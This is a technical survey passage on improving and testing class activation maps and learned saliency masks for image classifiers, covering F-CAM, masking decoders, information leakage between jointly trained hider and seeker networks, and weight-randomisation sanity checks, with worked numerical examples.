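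Suppose one coarse cell has the value 1 and is the mean of two fine cells, for which the first guess is 0 and 3. If matching the coarse value has priority, the solution is −0.5 and 2.5. These still average to 1, but averaging could not produce either value from a single coarse value of 1, so the method can sharpen a peak. However, the extra detail comes from the guess, and Y itself already mixes the network's features with details that a small convolutional network takes from the photograph. Whether class weights still give a correct CAM is an open question that the method's tests don't address. The method's standard setting also only doubles the grid, from 7×7 to 14×14.

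Li and colleagues tested object localisation, using an existing method to separate the main object from the background by its features. They counted a hit when the predicted box had an IoU above 0.5 with a labelled box. The images were 448×448 pixels, and all upsamplers doubled the grid.

| Features | Images with a hit |
|---|---|
| Coarse DINOv2 | 39.74% |
| Bilinear | 36.08% |
| JAFAR | 25.20% |
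| AnyUp | 26.59% |
| Weighted reverse convolution | 41.34% |

JAFAR and AnyUp did much worse than the coarse features they started from, although both improve segmentation when a linear layer is trained on labels. Sharper features can therefore make an object harder to find, so the coarse map belongs in any comparison as a baseline. This was not a test of CAMs, which use class weights to pick out the object.

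The training images may matter as well. *Upsample Anything* (2025) argues that methods like JAFAR and AnyUp need training on a whole dataset and perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of images, networks and resolutions. A hospital that applies an upsampler trained on ImageNet photographs to chest X-rays could face all three problems at once. Retraining on its own unlabelled scans would be safer and need not take much compute, since AnyUp trained in about five hours on a single GPU.

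## Decoders trained with class information

Label-driven decoders use class information during training, unlike expansion networks and feature upsamplers, which train without class labels. This information can come from a CAM, which provides rough labels for individual pixels, or from the classifier's score, which the decoder learns to preserve or sharply lower by hiding parts of the image.

Belharbi and colleagues used the CAM for their method, F-CAM. Like the expansion network, F-CAM combines a frozen classifier with a decoder that has skip connections, so the two methods differ mainly in what the decoder learns to output. The F-CAM experiments come closest to testing what class information adds, although they don't include the expansion network as a baseline.

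### Pixel labels from a coarse CAM

F-CAM's decoder outputs two maps at image size, one for the foreground and one for the background. At each pixel the two values are probabilities that sum to 1. Nobody has drawn masks for the training images, so the pixel labels come from the enlarged CAM of the image's true class:

1. Find a threshold with Otsu's method, which splits the CAM's values into a high group and a low group that differ as much as possible. Every pixel above the threshold is a candidate for the foreground.
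2. Take the lowest n% of the pixels as candidates for the background.
3. At each training step, draw one pixel at random from each set and train the decoder on those two labels.

The earlier picture of a pale cat on a dark rug shows how reliable such labels are. Its CAM had the rows 1, 1, 0, then 6, 5, 2, then 9, 6, 4, and each cell covered 3×3 pixels. Without interpolation, Otsu's method puts the threshold between 2 and 4, so the foreground set is the five cells with values of 4 or more. Of their 45 pixels, 36 lie on the cat and 9 on the rug. If n is a third, the background set is the top row of cells, where 21 pixels lie on the rug and 6 on the top of the cat. About a fifth of the labels in each set are wrong.

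A decoder that fitted every label would only reproduce the blocks of the CAM. Suppose instead that the decoder only has information about whether a pixel looks like cat or rug. A pixel drawn from the foreground set lies on the cat with probability 0.8, and one drawn from the background set does so with probability 0.22. The loss is lowest when the output for cat pixels equals the share of their labels that are foreground, 0.8/(0.8 + 0.22) = 0.78. For rug pixels, that share is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.78) = 0.20. Any threshold between 0.20 and 0.78 then separates the whole cat from the rug, including the top strip that the CAM labelled as background.

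The decoder can correct the labels because most of them are right and it applies what it learns to many pixels and many images. Belharbi and colleagues sample only a few pixels at a time so that the decoder doesn't overfit the wrong labels. In the example, the CAM's values on the cat ranged from 1 to 9, but the decoder gives every part of the cat 0.78, so the map no longer shows which part mattered most.

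### Three terms in the loss

With the classifier frozen, the decoder minimises

L = α · Σ_(p∈Ω′) H(Y_p, S_p) + λ · R(S, X) + size penalty

Ω′ is the set of two sampled pixels, Y_p is the label of pixel p, and S_p is the decoder's pair of probabilities for that pixel. The published formula also includes the classification loss, but this is constant once the classifier's weights are frozen. The class label therefore affects the decoder only by determining which CAM is used to sample the pixels.

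H is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the assigned label. It is 0.11 if the decoder gives a foreground pixel a foreground probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The term is "partial" because it leaves out all other pixels.

R is a conditional random field (CRF) term, which favours the same label for nearby pixels of similar colour:

R(S, X) = Σ_t S_tᵀ · W · (1 − S_t)

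S_t is one of the two maps written as a column of numbers, and W holds a weight for every pair of pixels, which is large when the two are close together and alike in colour. If one pixel of a pair is entirely foreground and the other entirely background, the pair adds twice its weight to the penalty. A border through the cat's fur, where neighbours might have a weight of 0.9, adds 1.8 per pair. A border along the cat's outline, where the weight might be 0.1, adds 0.2. Belharbi and colleagues set λ to only 2×10⁻⁹, but the penalty still matters because a 224×224 image has about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels.

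The size penalty counteracts CAMs' tendency to mark only the most distinctive part of an object. It is formulated as a constraint that the values of each map sum to at least zero. Probabilities always satisfy this constraint, so the effect comes from the log-barrier method used to enforce it, which adds a penalty proportional to the negative logarithm of each map's area. If f is the share of the image marked as foreground, the penalty is proportional to −log f − log(1 − f). This expression is 2.41 when the foreground fills a tenth of the image and falls to its minimum of 1.39 when it fills half. On its own, the penalty would make every object fill half the image, so the sampled pixels and the colour term have to counterbalance it.

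### Localisation scores

Belharbi and colleagues tested F-CAM on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which contains photographs of 200 bird species with labelled boxes, and on 100 classes of OpenImages. They trained decoders with the CAM and with five later methods that compute the channel weights differently or use other layers. The table gives the ResNet50 scores before and after adding the decoder.

| Map that supplies the pixels | CUB, MaxBoxAcc | OpenImages, PxAP |
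|---|---|---|
| CAM | 71.5 → 90.3 | 56.8 → 72.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 73.1 → 90.5 | 60.1 → 70.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 81.9 → 91.0 | 60.2 → 66.3 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 76.3 → 90.7 | 54.3 → 64.4 |
| XGrad-CAM | 72.7 → 90.4 | 60.2 → 70.4 |
| LayerCAM | 85.2 → 92.4 | 61.1 → 65.3 |

The decoder improved every map on both datasets, and by much more than the feature upsamplers improved on interpolation in their own segmentation tests. On CUB, it narrowed the spread of the maps' scores from almost 14 points to about 2. On OpenImages, the best starting map, LayerCAM, improved least, and the plain CAM led to the best result. This may be because the decoder learns only from the CAM's highest and lowest values, whereas PxAP depends on the ranking of all pixels.

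On the stricter MaxBoxAccV2, F-CAM also raised the plain CAM's score on CUB from 62.1 to 79.4 with ResNet50. Its maps were much less sensitive to the choice of threshold, because their values cluster near 0 and 1. Most of the plain CAM's values lie near zero, so a small change in the threshold can change the box a lot. Belharbi and colleagues interpret the clustering as greater certainty about each pixel. That is true of the decoder, but cross-entropy pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1, so the clustering isn't evidence that the classifier was more certain.

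The decoder trains without human boxes or masks, but Belharbi and colleagues used validation images annotated with them, 1,000 for CUB and 2,500 for OpenImages, to choose n, α and the stopping point by localisation score. They found that a large n suits CUB, where birds often fill a small part of the picture, and a small n suits OpenImages. Someone without annotated images would have to guess n from the typical size of the objects.

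Selecting by localisation also affected the classifiers, because localisation peaks earlier in training than classification accuracy. The ResNet50 used for the CAM result on CUB classified only 65.1% of the birds correctly. When a hit also required the correct species, F-CAM's score fell from 90.3 to 59.1. A user with a fully trained classifier might therefore start from worse CAMs than these.

An F-CAM map takes 18.5 milliseconds to compute on ResNet50 with an older GPU. A Grad-CAM map takes 27.8 milliseconds because it needs a backward pass, and a plain CAM takes 0.3 milliseconds.

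### How much comes from the class label

Belharbi and colleagues also trained decoders without some of the loss terms. They averaged the scores over three classifiers (VGG16, InceptionV3 and ResNet50) and sampled pixels from the plain CAM.

| Training signal | CUB, MaxBoxAcc | OpenImages, PxAP |
|---|---|---|
| None (enlarged CAM) | 63.9 | 57.5 |
| Sampled pixels | 79.8 | 64.1 |
| Sampled pixels and size | 80.0 | 63.1 |
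| Sampled pixels and colour | 83.2 | 67.3 |
| All three | 86.5 | 70.6 |

The sampled pixels, which depend on the class, account for about 70% of the total gain on CUB and half of it on OpenImages. The colour and size terms, which use no labels, account for the rest. The size term adds 3.3 points on both datasets when used with the colour term. Without the colour term, it adds only 0.2 points on CUB and lowers the score by a point on OpenImages, presumably because the foreground then grows without regard to the object's edges.

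These figures probably overstate what the class label contributes by itself, because moving from the enlarged CAM to the sampled pixels also adds a trained decoder with skip connections, which could sharpen outlines regardless of its training signal. However, the colour and size terms couldn't locate anything alone. An image that is all foreground has a colour penalty of zero, and the size penalty applies equally to foreground and background. These label-free terms are useful once the CAM roughly locates the object, as in the expansion network's post-processing. F-CAM learns how to combine these kinds of information, whereas the expansion network relies on manual settings.

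The ablation does not test refining the enlarged CAM of each test image with the colour term and no decoder, which would take less compute. That comparison would show how much of the gain requires training.

### When the CAM misses the object

On some OpenImages test photographs, F-CAM marked the wrong thing. Belharbi and colleagues attribute this to the training labels, because the decoder learns from wrong pixels if the CAM largely misses the object. They describe detecting such cases as an open problem. In the cat example, if most training CAMs had peaked on the rug, the same calculation would have given the rug the higher probability, with an equally crisp outline.

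The decoder tends to correct occasional misses, however, because the correct labels outnumber them. This helps localisation but is worrying if the map is meant to explain the classifier. Suppose a classifier relies on the lungs in most X-rays but on a scanner mark in a few. The decoder learns from the majority that lungs are foreground, and would probably highlight the lungs in those few as well, even though their coarse CAMs correctly highlighted the mark. An F-CAM map can therefore hide the kind of error that people use saliency maps to find.

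F-CAM isn't class-specific either, even though it uses class labels. Its single foreground map can represent an object of any class. Belharbi and colleagues say the method could easily be extended to several labels, but they didn't test this. A user who needs a map for one class has to combine F-CAM's outline with the coarse CAM for that class.

### Learning what to hide

A decoder can also learn from the classifier's output on a masked image instead of copying a CAM. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two regions that such a mask could mark. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification by itself, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. These regions can differ a lot. In a photograph of several seals, part of one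 seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence, but destroying the evidence meant removing a much larger area.

They look for a mask M that serves both purposes. For an image X, a class c and the classifier's probability f_c, the loss is

L(M) = λ_1 · TV(M) + λ_2 · AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ_3 · f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ_4

The total variation TV adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is lower for smoother masks. AV is the average mask value, so it is lower for smaller masks. The third term is low when the classifier recognises the class in the part of the image that the mask keeps, and the last term is low when it can't recognise the class in the rest. The function Φ(X, M) = X·M + A·(1 − M) replaces the hidden part of the image X with a filler image A.

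Dabkowski and Gal set λ_4 to 0.3 so that lowering the probability f_c still noticeably reduces the last term when f_c is already small. Reducing f_c from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers f_c^0.3 from 0.25 to 0.13, whereas f_c itself falls by only 0.009.

Earlier work had optimised a separate mask for each image, which usually takes more than 100 steps. Dabkowski and Gal trained a decoder to predict the mask in one pass. It takes features at several resolutions from a frozen ResNet-50, and a class filter first weakens the cells that don't match the requested class:

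Y_ij = X_ij · σ(X_ij · C_s)

X_ij is the vector of last-layer features in one cell, C_s is a learned vector for class s, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. If C_s were the classifier's own weights for class s, X_ij · C_s would be the cell's CAM value. In the earlier cat-and-dog picture, a request for "cat" would then keep 99.8% of the features in the cat's cell, where the CAM value is 6, and 12% of those in the dog's cell, where it is −2. The decoder produces a 56×56 mask, and bilinear interpolation enlarges it to 224×224.

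The class filter didn't work at first because training always supplied the true class, so the decoder learned to mask the dominant object regardless of the label. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and in those cases applied only the area term, which an empty mask minimizes. A decoder can evidently receive a class label at every training step and still produce maps that don't depend on it. This is easy to check by requesting a class that isn't in the picture and seeing whether the mask disappears.

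On ImageNet, the decoder trained against a ResNet-50 classifier had a localisation error of 36.7%, compared with 34.3% for a network trained on labelled boxes. Localisation error is the share of images where the predicted box fails to reach an IoU of 0.5 given the true class. The decoder processes more than a hundred images a second on a standard GPU.

Unlike F-CAM's loss, this loss measures the classifier's behaviour. If a classifier recognises ducks by the water around them, a mask trained on its scores should keep the water. However, the decoder learns a general rule from many images, so, like F-CAM, it could miss an unusual reason for one prediction.

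### Masks that trick the classifier

A mask can change the classifier's answer without covering the evidence. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that alters a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat. Such an adversarial mask satisfies the loss without explaining the classifier's original answer. The filler that replaces a masked region can also mislead the classifier. Plain green, for example, might suggest grass and raise the scores of animals that often appear on it.

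Their main defence is to vary the filler A, which is a strongly blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise, so the decoder can't rely on one kind of fill. The smoothness term also helps, as does using a decoder, since a network that must handle every image has less freedom than a mask optimised for a single image.

*Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* instead keeps changing the classifier. Its researchers argue that a fixed classifier uses only some of the useful evidence. Suppose every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy, and a mask trained on either would cover half the evidence. To cover all of it, they trained the mask to work against many classifiers. Their decoder maximises

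S(m, f) = (1/N) · Σ_n [ H(f((1 − m(x_n))·x_n)) − λ_R · ‖m(x_n)‖_1 ]

Here m(x_n) is the mask, and the classifier f receives only the part of the image outside it. H is now the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. The second term penalises the mask's total area. After each update of the classifier on original and masked images, the decoder takes a training step against the latest classifier or an earlier version. If the mask misses some evidence, the classifier can learn to use it, and the decoder must then mask that evidence too.

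| What the mask trains against | Entropy score | Classification-loss score |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed classifier | 53.5% | 75.9% |
| A changing set of classifiers | 36.1% | 37.3% |

The table gives localisation errors on ImageNet for two versions of the first term in S. Entropy gave lower errors than the classification loss, which the decoder can raise just by making one breed of dog look like another. Changing the classifier affected the error far more than changing this term did. The best method's error stayed between 36.0% and 36.3% over ten runs.

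The researchers also tested whether the fixed-classifier masks removed the evidence. Most classifiers failed on images with the masked part removed, but accuracy rose sharply after a standard program filled in the removed parts from nearby pixels. Enough of the object must therefore have remained visible, and the pattern of the mask caused the failures. Filling in did not help when the mask had been trained against changing classifiers. This test takes little computation and can be used on any learned mask.

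The fixed-classifier version got 53.5%, worse than the 36.1% with changing classifiers, partly because it had weak safeguards, with no smoothness term or random filler. Dabkowski and Gal also used a fixed classifier and reached 36.7%, nearly as good as the changing classifiers, although their decoder, unlike this one, needs the true class.

Someone who wants to explain one particular classifier has a stronger reason to keep it fixed. In the example of the two copies, a map that marks both halves locates the object correctly but misrepresents a classifier that uses only the left half. The decoder also has no class input, so its maps aren't class-specific. It even works on objects it has no label for. When trained on images from only half of ImageNet's classes, it had a localisation error of 40.0% over all classes, against 36.9% for a comparable version trained on all of them. This helps with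 finding objects, but suggests that the decoder has learned what objects look like in general.

### One mask for each class

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) return to a frozen classifier and train a network called the Explainer to output a separate mask for every class in one pass. The Explainer is a segmentation network with its own encoder, trained from scratch, so it doesn't depend on the classifier's architecture. It needs the classifier only during training, to measure how the masks change the class scores.

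For a training image, the masks of all the classes on its label are merged into a target mask m by taking the highest value at each pixel. The masks of the absent classes form a second mask, n, in the same way. The loss is

L = L_c + λ_e · L_e + λ_a · L_a + λ_tv · L_tv

- L_c is the classification loss on the part of the image that m keeps, summed over all classes, present and absent.
- L_e = (1/C) · Σ_c p_c · log p_c is the negative entropy of the classifier's C probabilities for the part that m hides.
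- L_a is the average value of m plus that of n, plus a penalty on each present class's mask if it is smaller than a minimum area or larger than a maximum.
- L_tv adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in m and n, which discourages ragged masks.

The area limits let an object be any size within a range. In an image of ten pixels with a minimum of one and a maximum of five, a mask that fully covers three pixels has no area penalty. A mask that fully covers seven exceeds the maximum by two pixels, so its penalty is 2/10.

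If the classifier gives each class an independent probability, as classifiers that allow several labels usually do, the entropy term favours a background that gives every class a probability of 0.37, where p·log p is lowest, over one that gives every class a probability near zero. When the probabilities must sum to 1, the term works as intended and favours an even spread.

The loss also can't separate two classes that appear in the same picture. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog and the Explainer swaps their masks, m and n stay the same, and so does every term of the loss. The Explainer has to learn which mask belongs to which class from photographs that contain only one of the two. If the classes always occur together in the training images, it can't learn this.

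Stalder and colleagues select the masks by the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions. This avoids choosing a threshold for what counts as a prediction, and it trains the Explainer on objects that the classifier misses. It also assumes that the classifier is rarely wrong on the training images. If the classifier were often wrong, the Explainer would learn to produce masks for classes that the classifier doesn't predict.

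Stalder and colleagues report better results than established methods on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, two collections of photographs that can each have several labels. The scores measure localisation, by how well the combined masks match human segmentations. The example images are more informative about the classifier. In one, the mask for "train" includes the tracks, as do the masks from the other methods they compared, so the classifier has probably learned to use tracks as evidence. In another, the mask for "horse" spreads to some bars below the animal. Most of the other methods mark only the horse, so the bars may be the Explainer's own mistake. A mask's sharpness doesn't show whether an extra region is evidence the classifier uses or a mistake by the Explainer, but comparing the mask with a coarse CAM of the same image is an easy way to find out.

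### Training the mask and the classifier together

Tagaris and Stafylopatis, two of the three researchers behind the expansion network, later turned to masks. In *Hide-and-Seek* (2020), they train a "hider", which decides for each pixel whether to show it, together with a "seeker", which classifies what remains. They write that an earlier study had added an unsupervised network to improve the resolution and detail of CAMs, "but to little effect", citing their own 2019 expansion-network paper. They give no figures to support this judgment.

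The joint loss is

J = α · J_clf + (1 − α) · J_mask

J_clf is the seeker's classification loss, and J_mask is the number of pixels shown. Training starts with α = 1, so that only the classification loss counts, and lowers α a little whenever that loss stops improving. The mask is binary, and the step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. Tagaris and Stafylopatis mostly get around this by ignoring the step when they compute the gradient.

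Before joint training, some hiders learned to reconstruct a grey version of the input image, which links them to the expansion network. On CIFAR10, four of the ten runs that started this way hid at least 90% of the pixels while keeping at least 90% of the original accuracy, compared with one in ten from each of the other starting points. Reconstruction may therefore be more useful as preparation for a class-based task than as the final goal, although ten runs are few.

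The table shows the best run on each dataset. Accuracy is relative to the same classifier trained on whole images, and the last column is calculated from the image size.

| Dataset | Relative accuracy | Pixels hidden | Average number shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.83% | 98.46% | 12 of 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.54% | 98.67% | 10 of 784 |
| CIFAR10 (10 kinds of object) | 95.95% | 96.15% | 39 of 1,024 |
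| CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) | 92.46% | 95.51% | 46 of 1,024 |

Tagaris and Stafylopatis conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is misleading, because their networks achieve both. But they define interpretability as the share of the input that the mask hides, and a mask that shows 39 scattered pixels would score very well without helping anyone understand the answer. The CIFAR10 result surprised them, since these images have few pixels to begin with. The seeker learns from masked images, so the mask can explain only this new classifier, not an existing frozen one.

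### When the mask gives away the answer

The more serious objection is that the hider can classify the image and pass the answer to the seeker through the shape of the mask. Suppose it shows one pixel in the top left corner for a cat and one in the top right for a dog. The seeker can learn this code because both networks train on the same loss, and it can then classify every image perfectly without seeing any part of an animal. A single visible pixel in a CIFAR10 image has 1,024 possible positions, which is more than enough to encode ten classes.

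In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) study this problem, which they call information leakage, and credit Jethani and colleagues (2021) with first identifying cases of it. In one of their examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector, which acts as the hider, can replace the temperature with zero on every warm day. The predictor learns that zero means "sales", so it stays perfectly accurate, but the explanation lists temperature as unimportant on exactly the days when it caused the sales.

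Ellinson and colleagues tested for leakage on artificial data with 11 random features. The sign of the eleventh determined which of the others affected the outcome, so it always mattered. INVASE, a method that trains both networks together and replaces hidden values with zero, marked this feature as important only about 51% of the time, close to the 50% that their analysis predicts if the zero stands for one of the two signs. L2X, another joint method, marked it about 58% of the time. They list the 2020 *Hide-and-Seek* among the methods that fill in zeros but didn't test it, so it is unknown whether its 39 pixels show evidence or a code.

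Jethani and colleagues address this with REAL-x, which trains the predictor first, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, and then trains the selector. Because the gaps are random, they contain no information about the class, so the predictor doesn't learn to infer the class from which parts are missing. REAL-x identified the eleventh feature every time. However, the predictor is difficult to train because it must handle any combination of missing features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature.

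Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but replace hidden values with random ones:

z_j = m_j · x_j + (1 − m_j) · x̂_j

The mask value m_j lies between 0 and 1, and x̂_j is a random draw from the values that feature j takes across the dataset. A hidden temperature then looks like an ordinary temperature from another day, so the predictor can't easily distinguish it from one that isn't hidden. The loss is the classification loss plus a penalty on the average mask value, and the penalty's weight grows with the square of the training time. The method also found the eleventh feature every time in its median run. It took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-x and more than an hour for INVASE.

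This defence is probably weaker for photographs. Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage is impossible if the mask is strictly on or off and the replacement values fit the visible ones, but in practice they draw each value independently. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so independent draws look like noise, and a network could easily learn to recognise the noisy area and read its shape. Their method still found the eleventh feature when they made the artificial features strongly correlated, but their only image test used small handwritten 3s and 8s. In that test, both their method and REAL-x marked the left-hand arcs that distinguish the two digits.

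A frozen classifier never trains on masked images, so it cannot learn a code in which the mask itself signals the class, such as by the position of a pixel in the corner. This protects the decoders of Dabkowski and Gal and of Stalder and colleagues from learned codes but leaves them exposed to adversarial masks, because the classifier may respond unpredictably to masked images. Training a copy of the classifier on randomly masked images, as REAL-x does with its predictor, would reduce both problems, but the maps would then explain the copy instead of the original classifier.

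*Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* trains its changing classifiers on masked images, but it trains the decoder to make those images harder to classify, so a mask whose shape revealed the class would increase the decoder's loss. F-CAM never gives its masks to a classifier, so no classifier can learn to infer the class from their shape, but its training also doesn't test whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction.

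## Testing a map and comparing the methods

A sharp outline looks equally convincing whether or not the classifier used the object inside it, so a builder needs to test a decoder before anyone relies on its maps. Tests that need no annotated images should come first, because they can rule out a map as an explanation of a class within minutes. Measuring faithfulness takes many more runs of the classifier, and measuring localisation requires hand-drawn boxes or masks.

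Most of these tests are worth running on both the finished map and the decoder's output alone. The expansion network's refined CAM gets its class information from the coarse CAM, so it can pass a test that the decoder's output alone would fail.

### Asking about a second class

The simplest test is to compute a map for each of two classes that appear in the same photograph and check whether the maps differ. Spearman rank correlation is a convenient measure because it compares only how the two maps rank the pixels. A result of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

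In the earlier cat-and-dog picture, the coarse cat map has the values 6, 1, 0 and −2, and the dog map has −3, 2, 0 and 6, so their rank correlation is −0.8. A feature upsampler that only averages coarse cells should also produce clearly different maps, since it sharpens each one separately. For a reconstruction decoder, the correlation is exactly 1 because the decoder does not take the class as input. It is also exactly 1 for F-CAM, which has one foreground map for all classes. The refined CAM would change because its region would grow from the dog instead of the cat, but that change comes from the coarse CAM.

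A correct method can produce similar maps for two classes if their output weights are similar, as those of "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" probably are. A safer test uses two unrelated classes and also checks how much the coarse CAM changes for the same pair.

A map can pass this test without explaining the classifier. For example, a program that outlined whichever object the user named would pass without using the classifier.

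### Randomising the classifier's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on the trained weights. They started at the output layer and worked down through the network, which they call cascading randomisation.

Randomising only the output weights is enough to give an informative test of a decoder. Suppose the cat's weights in the example change from 2 and −1 to −1 and 1. The coarse cat map becomes −3, 0, 0 and 2, which almost completely reverses its order (rank correlation −0.95), but a reconstruction decoder's output does not change.

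Adebayo and colleagues ran the full cascade on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM gets fine detail by multiplying a coarse Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

The expansion network may fail in the same way as Guided Grad-CAM, because it also combines a coarse class map with sharp detail that is the same for every class. For example, if four pixels have coarse values of 3, 3, 1 and 1 and fine values of 0, 5, 0 and 5, their products are 0, 15, 0 and 5. If randomisation reverses the coarse values to 1, 1, 3 and 3, the products become 0, 5, 0 and 15. The rank correlation between the two coarse maps is −1, but between the two sets of products it is 0.78, because the zeros stay in place.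 A refined CAM could likewise keep its outline after randomisation, as long as the coarse CAM still peaks somewhere on the same object.

Randomising deeper layers raises the question of whether to retrain the decoder, which doesn't arise for plain CAMs. Without retraining, the decoder receives features unlike any it was trained on, and its output probably becomes garbled. The method then appears to pass the test, although a reconstruction decoder still has no information about any class. If the decoder is retrained on the randomised classifier, it will probably reproduce the photograph again, because random layers can preserve much of an image and skip connections from intact layers carry nearly all of it.

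A label-driven decoder can also wrongly fail the randomisation test if it is not retrained. F-CAM uses the output weights only in training, so randomising them afterwards does not change its maps, but a decoder retrained on the new CAMs would learn different labels. The Explainer of Stalder and colleagues has its own encoder, so even randomising the whole classifier would not change its masks until the Explainer was retrained.

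*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its trained mask models pass the test, because their maps became less similar as the researchers randomised more layers. But if the mask model was not retrained, its reaction to unfamiliar features could explain this result. Reporting the test both with and without retraining would show whether it does.

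Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Applying this test to a decoder method requires training both a new classifier and a new decoder, so it suits someone developing a method rather than someone checking one map.

### What a randomisation test can get wrong

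Later researchers agree that an explanation should depend on the network but dispute how well randomisation measures this. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the images. In a photograph with one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so a correct method could give similar maps before and after randomisation.

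To avoid this, they joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. A correct map should mark the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation passed this test. Like plain gradients, it marked only the espresso for the trained network but marked both objects for a random one.

That seems to conflict with the finding by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation maps barely change between classes. Both results can be true if training on the pairs taught the network to suppress the irrelevant object in its features. Guided backpropagation could then show what the features keep, but not which class they support. Paired pictures would also be a good test of a decoder. A reconstruction decoder with skip connections should reproduce the espresso and the baboon equally well, while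 one without them might leave out the baboon.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise the more basic objection that randomising the upper layers leaves the features below them intact, and a faithful map has to reflect those features. In the cat-and-dog picture, the cell with no features has a value of 0 under any weights. If the cat's random weights happen to be 1 and 1, the map becomes 3, 2, 0 and 2. It still peaks on the cat because the cat's cell has the largest features, and its rank correlation with the original is 0.63. A tester needs several random draws to tell such an accident from a real failure.

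They also found that randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 could leave the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, because skip connections carry the signal around that layer. A map that hardly changes in that case may be correct.

Noise is another problem. Many researchers compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which for each patch includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

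where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the factor is about 0.5. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and so, nearly, is the factor. A map of pure noise therefore gets close to the best possible result, although it explains nothing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights themselves make gradients noisier, which would exaggerate how well gradient maps do.

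*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes changing the test by averaging over samples to reduce noise and replacing the similarity measure, which can be biased. Training a decoder twice on the unchanged classifier, from different random starts, is a simple precaution. The difference between the two sets of maps shows how much change to expect from noise alone.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a compact vision transformer, the network's built-in saliency map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, which would suggest almost no change. But the rank correlation was negative, and only 10.9% of the top tenth of patches stayed the same, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity even when they mark different places. Decoder maps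 are often smooth inside their outlines, so rank correlation and the overlap of the highest pixels are better measures for them.

Signs matter for the same reason. In the earlier example of an upsampler that separates fur from rug, the fur pixel has the features (2.8, 0.1) and the rug pixel has (1.2, 0.9). With the random weights −1 and 1, their values change from 5.5 and 1.5 to −2.7 and −0.3. The edge remains, but the fur now counts against the class. Comparing only absolute values or edges would miss this change.

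*FedXCrop* (2026) tests maps of diseased apple leaves, and its results give a rough idea of what correlations to expect. When the output layer was randomised, Grad-CAM maps from 40 images had an average rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals. This fell to 0.18 when the whole network was randomised. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, still had correlations of 0.75 after the output layer was randomised and 0.81 after the next block was. A decoder map with a correlation near 0.4 would have changed about as much as Grad-CAM does, while a correlation near 0.8 would be a cause for concern.

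*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, since even noise can pass. The objections to the test don't help a reconstruction decoder. Its output is the same whatever the classifier's output weights are, so no choice of images or similarity measure could change the result.

### Replacing the decoder with the photograph

To test whether the outlines come from the classifier, the builder can use the control suggested earlier and run the expansion network's post-processing on the photograph itself, keeping the coarse CAM the same. The builder then compares the two refined maps by IoU. If the two regions have 30 and 33 pixels and share 28, the IoU is 28/35, or 0.8. Averaging this over a few hundred images measures how much difference the decoder makes.

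The result can go three ways:

- If the maps agree closely and score equally well, the decoder is unnecessary.
- If the photograph gives better outlines, the decoder is only blurring them.
- If the decoder gives better outlines, it may be leaving out texture that the classifier's features don't keep. That would be worth investigating, though ordinary blur might have the same effect.

To rule out ordinary blur, the builder should tune the post-processing separately for the photograph. Fur has more texture in the raw photograph than in a reconstruction, so the photograph probably needs more smoothing before the Sobel filter.

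An accurate reconstruction can have nearly the same edge strengths as the photograph and still produce different regions, because small differences can matter near the growth limit.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. Some of the maps closely resembled it. The methods whose maps resembled it most, guided backpropagation and its variants, were also the ones that barely responded to randomisation. The researchers warn that a viewer who sees a bird's edges highlighted may take this as confirmation that the network recognised the bird.

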